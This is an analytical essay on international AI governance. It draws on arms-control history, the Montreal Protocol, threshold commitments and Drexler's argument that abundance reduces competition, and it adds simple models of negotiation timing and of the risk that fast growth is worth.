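A ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) would have been easiest to verify before either superpower finished developing them, because satellites and radar could detect test flights. Once a country had tested enough to deploy MIRVs, only inspectors could have determined how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union would not accept them. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) describes how the governments used up the time before deployment. President Johnson proposed talks in January 1967, but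 Soviet leaders wanted to catch up first and did not show real interest until June 1968. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks could not begin. The next president, Richard Nixon, took office in 1969, and his administration needed until November to prepare its position. By June of that year, the United States had already flown seven tests and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

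The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in May 1972 that limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected this to favour the United States. One of their officials calculated that the 1,710 missiles the agreement allowed the Americans would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. But the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year. Historians at the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office write that a couple of hundred of these missiles could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

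In late 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) but doesn't accept that this was an oversight. The White House tied its offer to ban MIRVs to inspections and the dismantling of Soviet early-warning radars, terms it knew Moscow could not accept. Moscow's counter-offer would have banned deployment but allowed testing, which suited the Soviets, who had yet to test MIRVs.

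Speed was only part of the problem. In June 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were while there was still time to check. Nixon turned him down because he wanted the US to be ahead. If the technology had developed more slowly, Nixon would still have refused, but later governments would have had another chance.

AI may have a similar period in which limits are easiest to check. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may be able to notice it, but a finished model is a file that is easy to copy. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its release. They think governments can do little to stop models from spreading after training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than building it.

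### How much changes during a negotiation

If AI time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a negotiation that lasts t months. The table compares the seven-month doubling time of early 2025 with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026.

| Length of the negotiation | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
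|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| 30 months (the first SALT talks) | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so the right-hand column rises steeply. A 27-hour time horizon would reach almost seven weeks of full-time work after one year and about sixteen months after two.

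Thomas Kwa, who helped devise the time horizon measure, warned in a note for METR (2026) that doubling a model's horizon does not mean it can automate twice as much work. A better model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software, and one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Kwa is especially wary of horizons of months or years, because human projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks do not.

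As a partial check, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A rough curve through these figures suggests that in October agents succeeded half the time on tasks of only about two hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR gives for the best public models on its benchmark. But the same curve implies that this length doubles every three to five months, close to METR's rate. OpenAI and METR estimate human times differently, so the comparison is loose. If it is roughly right, AI's performance in real research lags the benchmark by about a year but grows almost as fast. Governments would then have about a year longer to prepare than the benchmark suggests, but keeping negotiations current would be no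 easier.

A rule also doesn't become ten times worse when AI can handle tasks ten times as long. A direct line between two leaders is as useful after a new weapon arrives as before, and a duty to report accidents would probably stay useful too. The pace of AI progress matters most for rules that set a technical threshold, such as a limit on models above a certain size or a list of capabilities that need a licence. A rule of this kind that takes two years to negotiate may end up covering either nothing dangerous or nearly everything on the market.

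### Agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis and Chernobyl

States can move much faster than the SALT negotiators did. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement less than eight months later, on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. On 5 August, the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It entered into force that October, less than a year after the crisis.

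The crisis had shown both governments how dangerous slow communication could be. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes an American working paper that proposed the link for emergencies developing "at a rate which appeared to preclude the use of normal consultative procedures". Many crises in a compressed century would fit that description.

Both agreements built on earlier work. PNND, a network of legislators who work for nuclear disarmament, notes that ideas and drafts for a hotline had existed since 1954. Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests that same year, and the three nuclear powers began formal talks in 1958. For years they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft that left underground tests out. The final round in Moscow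 took less than two weeks because the negotiators already had a text and had given up on banning underground tests, the hardest part.

The response to Chernobyl was even quicker. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It took effect in October. This agreement also built on earlier work. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in early 1985, and in the summer of 1986 experts needed only about four weeks to turn them into a treaty.

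The agreements that required more of governments took much longer. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Fear seems to have helped governments finish agreements that were nearly ready and easy to accept, but it helped much less with those that required inspections or expensive changes at home.

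If change came ten times faster, the five months after Chernobyl would have brought about four years of change at the ordinary pace. The nine years of change between the first hotline proposals and the hotline itself would have taken eleven months. Diplomats can't rely on having a draft ready when a shock comes if most of the technology it covers is less than a year old. But they can prepare now for problems that are already visible, and AI may eventually speed up the drafting.

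### Rules that can change without a new treaty

A treaty can let its members make some revisions without ratifying each one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives its members two ways to change it. To bring a new chemical under control, they adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, they adopt an adjustment, which binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notification. If members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones.

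The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments took effect after about eight months and the amendment after more than 25, which shows how much time an adjustment can save. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about fivefold in the shorter period and about 130-fold in the longer one.

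An AI agreement could copy this by fixing its purpose and scope in the treaty and leaving the numbers to adjustments. One such number is the amount of computation above which a training run needs inspection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit that catches every model of a certain ability today would miss equally able models in two years, because training them would take about a ninth of the computation. Negotiators could write a threefold annual cut in the limit into the treaty and adjust it as the evidence changed. The EU's AI Act has similar flexibility within the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law.

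But there are good reasons to doubt that rivals would accept binding adjustments for AI. No country's security depended on CFCs, a few companies made most of them, and substitutes turned out cheaper than expected. The Montreal Protocol's members have always reached consensus on adjustments, so no major power has had to obey one it voted against. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly to keep its veto. Later arms control treaties have been more cautious. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, let a joint commission change technical details but not the two countries' substantive rights or obligations. Changing an AI limit might count as changing those rights or obligations, since a new number could decide whether a country may train its next model.

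International shipping uses a compromise between a vote and full ratification. Governments adopted several amendments to a 1960 convention on safety at sea, but too few ratified them for any to take effect. Under the 1974 version, technical amendments enter into force on a set date unless enough members object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, but even with this procedure the rules took effect only a year and a half later, in July 2004. Countries that don't want to comply can also protect themselves by objecting.

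Voluntary guidelines can be adopted faster than laws because nobody has to wait for a legislature. Gary Marchant recommends them for AI for this reason in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalls colleagues insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote. But about two-thirds of the 634 sets of voluntary AI rules he and a colleague examined had no public mechanism for making sure anyone followed them. Marchant also finds that guidelines work better where everyone has a reason to follow them, such as making products compatible, and worse where following them hurts profits. A country that feared losing the lead in AI would have an even stronger reason to ignore them than a company protecting its profits.

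Agreements also differ in what happens when a revision fails. The 1899 balloon ban lapsed, so a state that disliked it only had to wait. Under the Montreal Protocol, the old limits stay in place until members agree on new ones, so a country that blocks an adjustment is still bound by them. The Montreal arrangement seems safer for a fast-moving technology, although an outdated limit can lead states to compete in whatever it doesn't cover, as happened with warheads under SALT.

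### Commitments that start at a threshold

States could also agree now on what they will do if AI reaches a certain level of capability. They might promise, for example, that once any model can carry out a long cyberattack on its own, they will secure that model against theft and let foreign inspectors test it. Negotiators can do the slow work in advance, and a government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing because it expects never to have to act.

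The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If the danger begins at a time horizon of L, the preparations take p months and horizons double every d months, then the states need to act at

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{L}{2^{p/d}}$$

Suppose they fear AI that can do 1,000-hour hacking projects and would need six months to put protections in place. If the length of project AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold should be about 315 hours. Allowing for the 2.3-fold measurement error that ErnestScribbler considered possible would lower it to about 137 hours. If protections took a year, the threshold would be about 43 hours, with the same allowance for error. That would catch many harmless models, and companies would object, with some justification.

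Agreeing on whether someone has crossed the line may be harder than setting it. Anthropic made a commitment of this kind to itself. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors), the line is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that one key measure showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

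That range includes values above and below the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

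So even a company that had written its own threshold and invited outsiders to check it left room for dispute. Two rival governments would presumably share less data and have more to lose by admitting that they had crossed a line. The eleven weeks are also a problem, because at the current rate time horizons grow by about 60% in that time. Governments could avoid some of this by choosing a trigger that is easier to observe, such as the size of a data centre, and by making the commitment start automatically unless the parties agree that it is unnecessary. But such a trigger will usually indicate danger less accurately, so they would have to accept more false alarms.

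### Would more frequent shocks help?

If a crisis can produce a treaty in months, a decade with ten times as many crises might produce many treaties, but still too few, because new crises can disrupt negotiations already under way. A simple invented model illustrates this. Suppose every shock starts a negotiation that takes five months and fails if another shock arrives in that time. If shocks arrive at random about once a decade, 96% of negotiations succeed, and a century brings 9.6 agreements. If a century of technological change is compressed into a decade, shocks arrive about once a year, only 66% of negotiations succeed, and the decade brings 6.6 agreements. If negotiations take a year, the same compression reduces the number of agreements from 9.0 to 3.7.

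In this model, states sign more agreements per calendar year when shocks come faster, but not enough to keep up with the technology. The model is probably too pessimistic about the effect of a second shock, which can also push reluctant governments towards a deal. However, it overestimates how often shocks lead to agreements, since most don't even start a negotiation.

Shocks can focus attention on a problem. OpenAI recorded 77% more staff time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, and the growth sped up after one of that year's AI hacking incidents. Governments are less free than a company to reassign staff. The same few ministers and officials would have to deal with each new emergency while negotiating over the last one, with no more working hours than before.

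Some shocks also make rivals less willing to talk. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and a Paris summit that was due to discuss a test ban collapsed two weeks later. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the SALT arms talks by more than a year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the second SALT treaty, which it never ratified. In each case, one government blamed the other for a deliberate act. Chernobyl, by contrast, was an accident that could have happened elsewhere, and the Cuban crisis, though it began with a deliberate act, left both leaders afraid of nuclear war.

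AI incidents could easily fall between these types. If an AI system broke into a country's power grid, the victim might not know whether a rival had ordered the attack or lost control of the system, and it might have only hours to decide how to respond. Frequent incidents of this kind would worsen rivalries unless governments had some trusted way to explain themselves. Accident notification is therefore a good subject for an early agreement. Such an agreement would require little of governments and would not go out of date quickly, and drafters could start from the convention states adopted after Chernobyl.

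## Would much greater wealth give states less reason to compete?

Rapid change gives governments less time to reach agreements, but it could also make them so rich that they have less to fight about. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in a talk titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and a 2024 essay with the same title develops it. The title combines "utopia" with the economist's idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

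### Why a thousandfold increase differs from a 50% increase

If two states each hold half of the world's resources and the total is fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half and one state takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with 15% of the original total, down from 50%. But if the total grows a thousandfold, a state that gets only 10% has 200 times as much as it started with.

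Which option is greediest also depends on how much total resources grow. With 50% growth, a state that takes all the new resources leaves its rival no worse off, while one that takes 90% of the total makes its rival much poorer. With thousandfold growth, taking 90% of the total is more generous than taking all the new resources, because the remaining 10% is about 100 times the original total.

This explains why the poorer state might accept a small share, but not why the richer one would stop at half. Drexler explains the richer state's restraint by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of wealth is worth less to someone who already has more. He uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A state that keeps its half of a thousandfold larger total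 gains about ten doublings. Taking 90% instead would add less than one more.

Trying to take that last bit would also provoke opposition and perhaps war. Drexler writes that "greed brings risk" and concludes that each state does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. He thinks fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in such a world.

No government has had to plan for growth like this. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. Even at 30% a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, it takes 26 years. Drexler admitted in 2018 that officials could not yet seriously discuss such a future. He suggested that outsiders work out draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments could turn to these drafts when events discredited their old plans.

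In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to a country that leads in AI. They argue that a guaranteed 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same amount on average, so the preference comes entirely from risk aversion.

The more total resources grow, the more a leader stands to lose by gambling on taking everything instead of accepting a certain share. Suppose the leader holds half of today's resources, has logarithmic utility, and would be left with only what it holds today if it gambled and lost. If the total grows by half, an 80% chance of taking everything is worth about as much to it as a certain 80% share. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same gamble is worth only about as much as a certain 22% share. In that case, the leader could promise its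 rivals three-quarters of the total and still do better than by gambling, but the rivals would have to believe that it would keep its word after it had won.

### When would it pay to seize more?

How well this works depends on what a state loses if it reaches for more and fails. As an illustration, take two states that each hold half of a total of 1. The total is about to grow by a factor of G. A state can accept half of the enlarged total, or it can try to seize 90%, which succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and the state still has its original 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if

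$$p > \frac{\ln G}{\ln(1.8\,G)}$$

The numerator is the value of the growth to a state that accepts its half, and the denominator is the difference in value between succeeding and failing. The table shows the chance of success above which a state should make the attempt. It also covers the case where conflict leaves the growth intact and the loser gets 10% of the enlarged total, and the case of a state with linear utility, which values each additional unit equally.

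| Growth of the total | Logarithmic utility, failure forfeits the growth | Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 10% of the enlarged total | Linear utility, failure forfeits the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 73% | 29% |
| 2-fold | 54% | 73% | 38% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 73% | 56% |

Drexler's argument works well when a state that competes and loses gets none of the growth. If a state would compete at even odds when total wealth grows by half, it should want to be almost certain of winning when wealth grows a thousandfold.

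But if the growth survives the conflict, its size doesn't change the choice each state faces. Everyone, including the loser, is far richer in the thousandfold world, but the winner still gets 1.8 times its fair share and the loser still gets a fifth of its fair share. With logarithmic utility, only those ratios affect the choice. So growth gives states a reason for restraint mainly when conflict would destroy the growth.

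The second row may be the most realistic for a compressed century without an industrial boom. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to raise average incomes to somewhat more than double their current level. They expect much larger gains only if robots and factories also multiply. A doubling raises the threshold to 54%, which would restrain a cautious government but not a confident one.

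Abundance also adds less to a state's reasons not to fight when war would already be ruinous. If a failed attempt left a state with a tenth of what it has today, the threshold would rise only from 82% for 50% growth to 94% for thousandfold growth. Two nuclear powers that fear each other's missiles are probably in this position.

A large war would probably destroy the growth, at least for some years, because AI depends on chip factories, data centres and power stations, which are easy to bomb and slow to rebuild. But a state can seize a larger share without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country at the technological frontier could buy up scarce minerals, build huge solar farms on the high seas or claim resources in space before anyone else can get there. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually grow far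 larger than all industry on Earth. The country that got there first could dominate the rest without fighting them or making any of them poorer than they are now.

A quiet grab of this kind reverses Drexler's argument. If a state loses nothing by failing, an attempt is worth making however small the chance of success, and growth makes the prize bigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse want states to agree on rules for space resources early, partly because other states would be more likely to step in against a clear breach of international law while they still could. Such rules would restore some of the risk that deters a state from starting a war.

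### How far ahead governments look

Drexler himself has doubts about logarithmic utility. In a note to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who could double an income of $100,000 a year, and then the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two doublings as equal, but he thinks most people would care far more about the first, because $100 million and $200 million look much alike from their current position.

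If he is right about this, his argument is stronger than the table suggests. Suppose a state's current resources give it half the satisfaction that resources could ever provide, so that utility is x/(x + 0.5). Then even if the loser keeps 10% of the enlarged total, the threshold rises from 74% for 50% growth to 90% for thousandfold growth. The benefit of winning also becomes about 290 times smaller, so a government that cared even slightly about its soldiers' lives would have little reason to try.

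This helps only while governments are judging the future from today's position. Someone who has lived on $100 million for a few years may start to want $200 million, so there is reason to agree on how to divide the wealth before it arrives. Drexler says his argument needs decision-makers to face what is in effect one decision about the whole expansion, rather than a series of small ones.

That seems to me the most fragile part, since growth at 50% a year takes 17 years to reach a thousandfold.

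A government that looks only one year ahead faces the 41% threshold 17 times and never the 92% threshold. Elections and budgets come every few years, and most governments would find it hard to give up an advantage now for wealth that their successors might enjoy.

### Relative gains

Political scientists debated a version of this question long before it was applied to AI. In 1968 Ernst Haas wrote that Western European states had stopped arguing over their slices of the pie and now argued over how to make it bigger. The trade disputes of the 1970s made that look premature. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco replied to later scholars who were also hopeful about cooperation. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority protects them. Grieco argued that a state will therefore worry about relative gains, meaning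 what it gains compared with its rivals, since a partner that later becomes an enemy can use its gains against it.

Grieco wrote a state's utility as

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. He expected k to be larger between rivals than between allies.

Under this formula, if k is zero, either of the two states that each hold half would accept as little as 0.05% of a thousandfold larger total, because that is as much as it has today. If k is 1, so that it minds a unit of disadvantage as much as it likes a unit of gain, it would refuse anything below about 33%, and further growth would hardly lower that figure. A concern for relative gains still allows an equal division, which leaves no gap, but it rules out many of the lopsided deals that abundance would otherwise make acceptable. This matters because real negotiations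 seldom end in an equal division.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains the same behaviour without assuming that states care about the gap for its own sake. States in his model want only to do well themselves, but one that gains more can turn its advantage into military force. Each state therefore has to watch what the other gains if the expected losses from war are low enough to make fighting a real option. If those losses are too high for either state to attempt it, the gap stops mattering and cooperation becomes possible.

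For AI, this means that the cost of using force matters as much as the amount of wealth, and new weapons could lower that cost while growth makes everyone richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and they think such swarms currently cost much less to build than to stop. A government facing that prospect would have good reason to worry about a rival's lead, even if it cared nothing for prestige.

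Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less when there are more than two states. Suppose each state cares only about how much it gains compared with the average of the others. If there are two states, neither has a reason to sign a deal that gives each of them 1 unit, because neither gains on the other. If there are eleven, two that make the same deal each move 0.9 units ahead of the average of the rest. A state that refuses to deal with one rival then risks falling behind the other nine if they make deals.

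Duncan Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when states aren't already in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Limits on the most capable AI systems often create that dilemma, but shared technical standards usually don't, because a state that departs from them mostly harms itself.

In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof of his main result. This dispute matters less for AI because Snidal agrees that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, so limits on the strongest systems depend on cooperation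 in something close to this two-state case, the hardest in his analysis. His result is more encouraging for agreements among the many countries behind them.

Wealth can also affect relations between states that never fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm partly to deter attacks and partly because arms influence how they settle disputes. A richer world can afford many more arms. If military spending stayed at 2.2% of world output, its 2016 share, while output grew a thousandfold, military budgets would be 22 times today's entire world output. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor to industry, which would make a nuclear winter much more likely if war came.

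Some disputes also concern things that growth cannot create more of. A world a thousand times richer would still contain only one Taiwan, for example. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a settlement between India and China that left China with what it already held and India with less than it wanted. Goodwill followed, but a larger share for one side still meant a smaller share for the other.

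### Status, power and leaders who always want more

People often want to be richer than others as well as rich. Drexler answers that growth can make everyone better off without changing who is richer than whom. In his talk, he described a future in which billionaires are still the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft, and he said he meant this seriously.

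This could satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but not two states that both want to be first, or a state that thinks it deserves a higher rank. Drexler accepts that status limits his argument and describes the desire for power over others as a remaining problem. More production cannot give everyone that kind of power, because one side can have it only if another lacks it.

Other desires may have no limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples of people who want to own galaxies as collector's items, to build more and more shrines to themselves, or to have more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Someone might also want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Such people have roughly linear utility, and in the worked example a leader with linear utility should try to seize 90% of a thousandfold larger total whenever the chance of success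 is above 56%. A leader who was 60% sure of winning would therefore try, and leaders who start wars have often been more confident than that.

Forethought uses billionaires' giving as weak evidence on whether wealth satisfies people. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This suggests that very rich people keep finding uses for their money. But it is better evidence about generosity than about aggression, because someone who keeps a fortune is not necessarily willing to fight for a larger one.

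Unlimited desires can even make a bargain easier if only one side has them. Forethought describes one group that would be happy with an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way and another that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible. The first could keep this galaxy and let the second have the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, so the first group would give up nearly all of them but lose almost nothing it cared about. States that want different things could make similar trades on a smaller scale. These trades fail when both sides want as much as possible, or when one side mainly wants to decide how the other lives.

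### Gains that go to a few

A thousandfold increase in total wealth gives a state less reason to compete only if the state expects to share in it. In the worked example, a state that expects half of the enlarged total should attempt to seize 90% only if its chance of success is above 92%. If it expects just 10%, the threshold falls to 71%. With an expected share of 1%, the threshold is 40%, about the same as when a state expects an equal share after 50% growth, even though it would be 20 times richer than today. With a share of 0.1%, the threshold is only 9%. A country that far behind would rarely have even a 9% chance of taking over, but it might still be willing to sabotage growth that mostly benefited others.

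MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons the gains could be very unequal. If machines do most of the work, most income may go to the owners of machines and land, and workers would have little way to catch up. Fast growth also turns a small lead in time into a large lead in wealth. A country one year ahead of another on the same path is 3.5% richer if economies grow at 3.5% a year, but twice as rich if they double every year. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio of the two countries' wealth keeps rising.

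The same problem arises within countries. A government whose citizens had gained little from AI would face less domestic pressure to protect the boom. Leaders might also restrict the technology to protect workers or established industries, which would delay or prevent the abundance that is supposed to make cooperation easier.

Sharing the gains more widely would give states less reason to compete, and abundance makes sharing cheap. Suppose total wealth were to grow a thousandfold, with a leading state expecting 90% of it and its rivals 10%. If the leader gave the rivals another 10% of the total, their wealth would double, while the leader would lose only about a sixth as much as they gained, counting each doubling of wealth as equally valuable. The leader's willingness to do this would depend partly on whether it feared what the rivals would do with the money.

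### Can defence make unequal wealth safe?

Drexler thinks technology could remove this fear. He says in the essay that states can have stable defences even when their resources are very unequal, so one state's wealth need not threaten another's security. In the talk he suggested that truly defensive systems could offer a way out of arms races, which often start because each side's preparations for defence look to the other like preparations for attack. If such defences existed, they would address both Grieco's argument and the worry about concentrated gains, because states in Powell's model are not concerned about a gap that cannot become a threat.

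The essay states this conclusion but leaves the argument for elsewhere. The best support for it may come from nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear arsenal makes an American invasion very unlikely. Deterrence works by threatening revenge, whereas Drexler wants systems that could not hurt anyone. But the example shows that a poor state can sometimes gain a good deal of security against a rich one.

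The more unequal the gains from AI are, the larger the cost advantage defenders would need over attackers. If two states devote the same share of their resources to a conflict and one has 90% of the total, the richer state can spend nine times as much. The poorer one is then safe only if attacking costs more than nine times as much as defending. With a split of 99 to 1, attacking would have to cost more than 99 times as much.

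*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) gives some support to Drexler's aim. It models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A single number represents everything that helps an attacker or a defender, apart from the size of their forces. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace.

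Moving gradually from strong offence to strong defence could be dangerous, however. Bressler and colleagues find that states do worst in the middle of that range, where they need large armies to deter attacks and any war is long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be short. Their model gives both states equal resources, so it doesn't show whether defence would hold against a much richer attacker.

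Defences also deter an attack only if the potential attacker believes they would work. Governments have often expected a quick victory and ended up in a long war, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914, Germany when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Iraq when it invaded Iran in 1980. AI-designed defences would be untested in war, so leaders would have even less evidence for judging their chances.

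Purely defensive systems can still make attacking more attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear power with highly effective missile defences could strike first without fearing retaliation. If it expected its rivals to build the same defences soon, it might feel pressure to strike before they did. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it easily, which would make later attacks less likely but intensify the race to get there.

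States could avoid some of these dangers by introducing the defences together, but they may not trust each other enough to do so. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev told him he did not believe the offer. Rivals would therefore need to agree on how to build and share defences before those defences could make other agreements easier.

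## Have richer and faster-growing countries been more peaceful and more careful?

Drexler argued that abundance should make states less eager to compete. Testing that against history requires separating how rich a country is from how fast it is growing. In 2000, for example, Japan was rich and barely growing, while China was poor and growing at about 8% a year. An AI boom would begin with very fast growth at today's incomes and bring great wealth later, so the evidence on growth matters most at the start of the boom and the evidence on wealth matters more towards the end.

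### Why richer people pay more for safety

The United States spent about 5% of its income on health in 1960 and more than 17% by the early 2010s. The share also rose in every other rich country with data. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) attributes this rise to diminishing marginal utility. As people get richer, another television adds little, but another year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have.

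Economists often write the satisfaction a person gets from consumption c as

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, and ū is a constant that makes life worth living. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithmic utility that Drexler used. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

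Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value Americans place on a year of life at roughly $250,000, or about 6 times their annual consumption of about $40,000. If consumption doubled, this ratio would rise only to 6.7 with logarithmic utility, but to 13 if γ is 2. Whether wealth makes people slightly or much more careful therefore depends on γ.

The evidence on γ is mixed. Jones cites a review that finds the value of life rises more slowly than income. But studies that follow changes over time find that it rises about twice as fast, which fits a γ of around 2. The health share of American research spending also grew from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, though he accepts that other causes could explain the increase.

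Health spending is also an easier test than AI safety. Someone who pays for a heart operation gets the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe also protects countries that paid nothing. Rich countries might therefore want much more safety and still wait for others to pay for it.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In Jones's 2023 model, society can use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The model implies that society should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

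| γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values is right. Jones made up both risks for illustration, so the table is much more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for forecasting.

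Faster growth doesn't always justify more total risk. If γ is 2, his formula implies that the total risk worth taking never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and yearly risk. Very fast growth raises the level of consumption at which society should stop, but society also reaches that level sooner.

Longer lives greatly raise the acceptable risk. In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. This is because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Elderly leaders who expected AI to cure their diseases might therefore resist a pause even if they had all the money they wanted.

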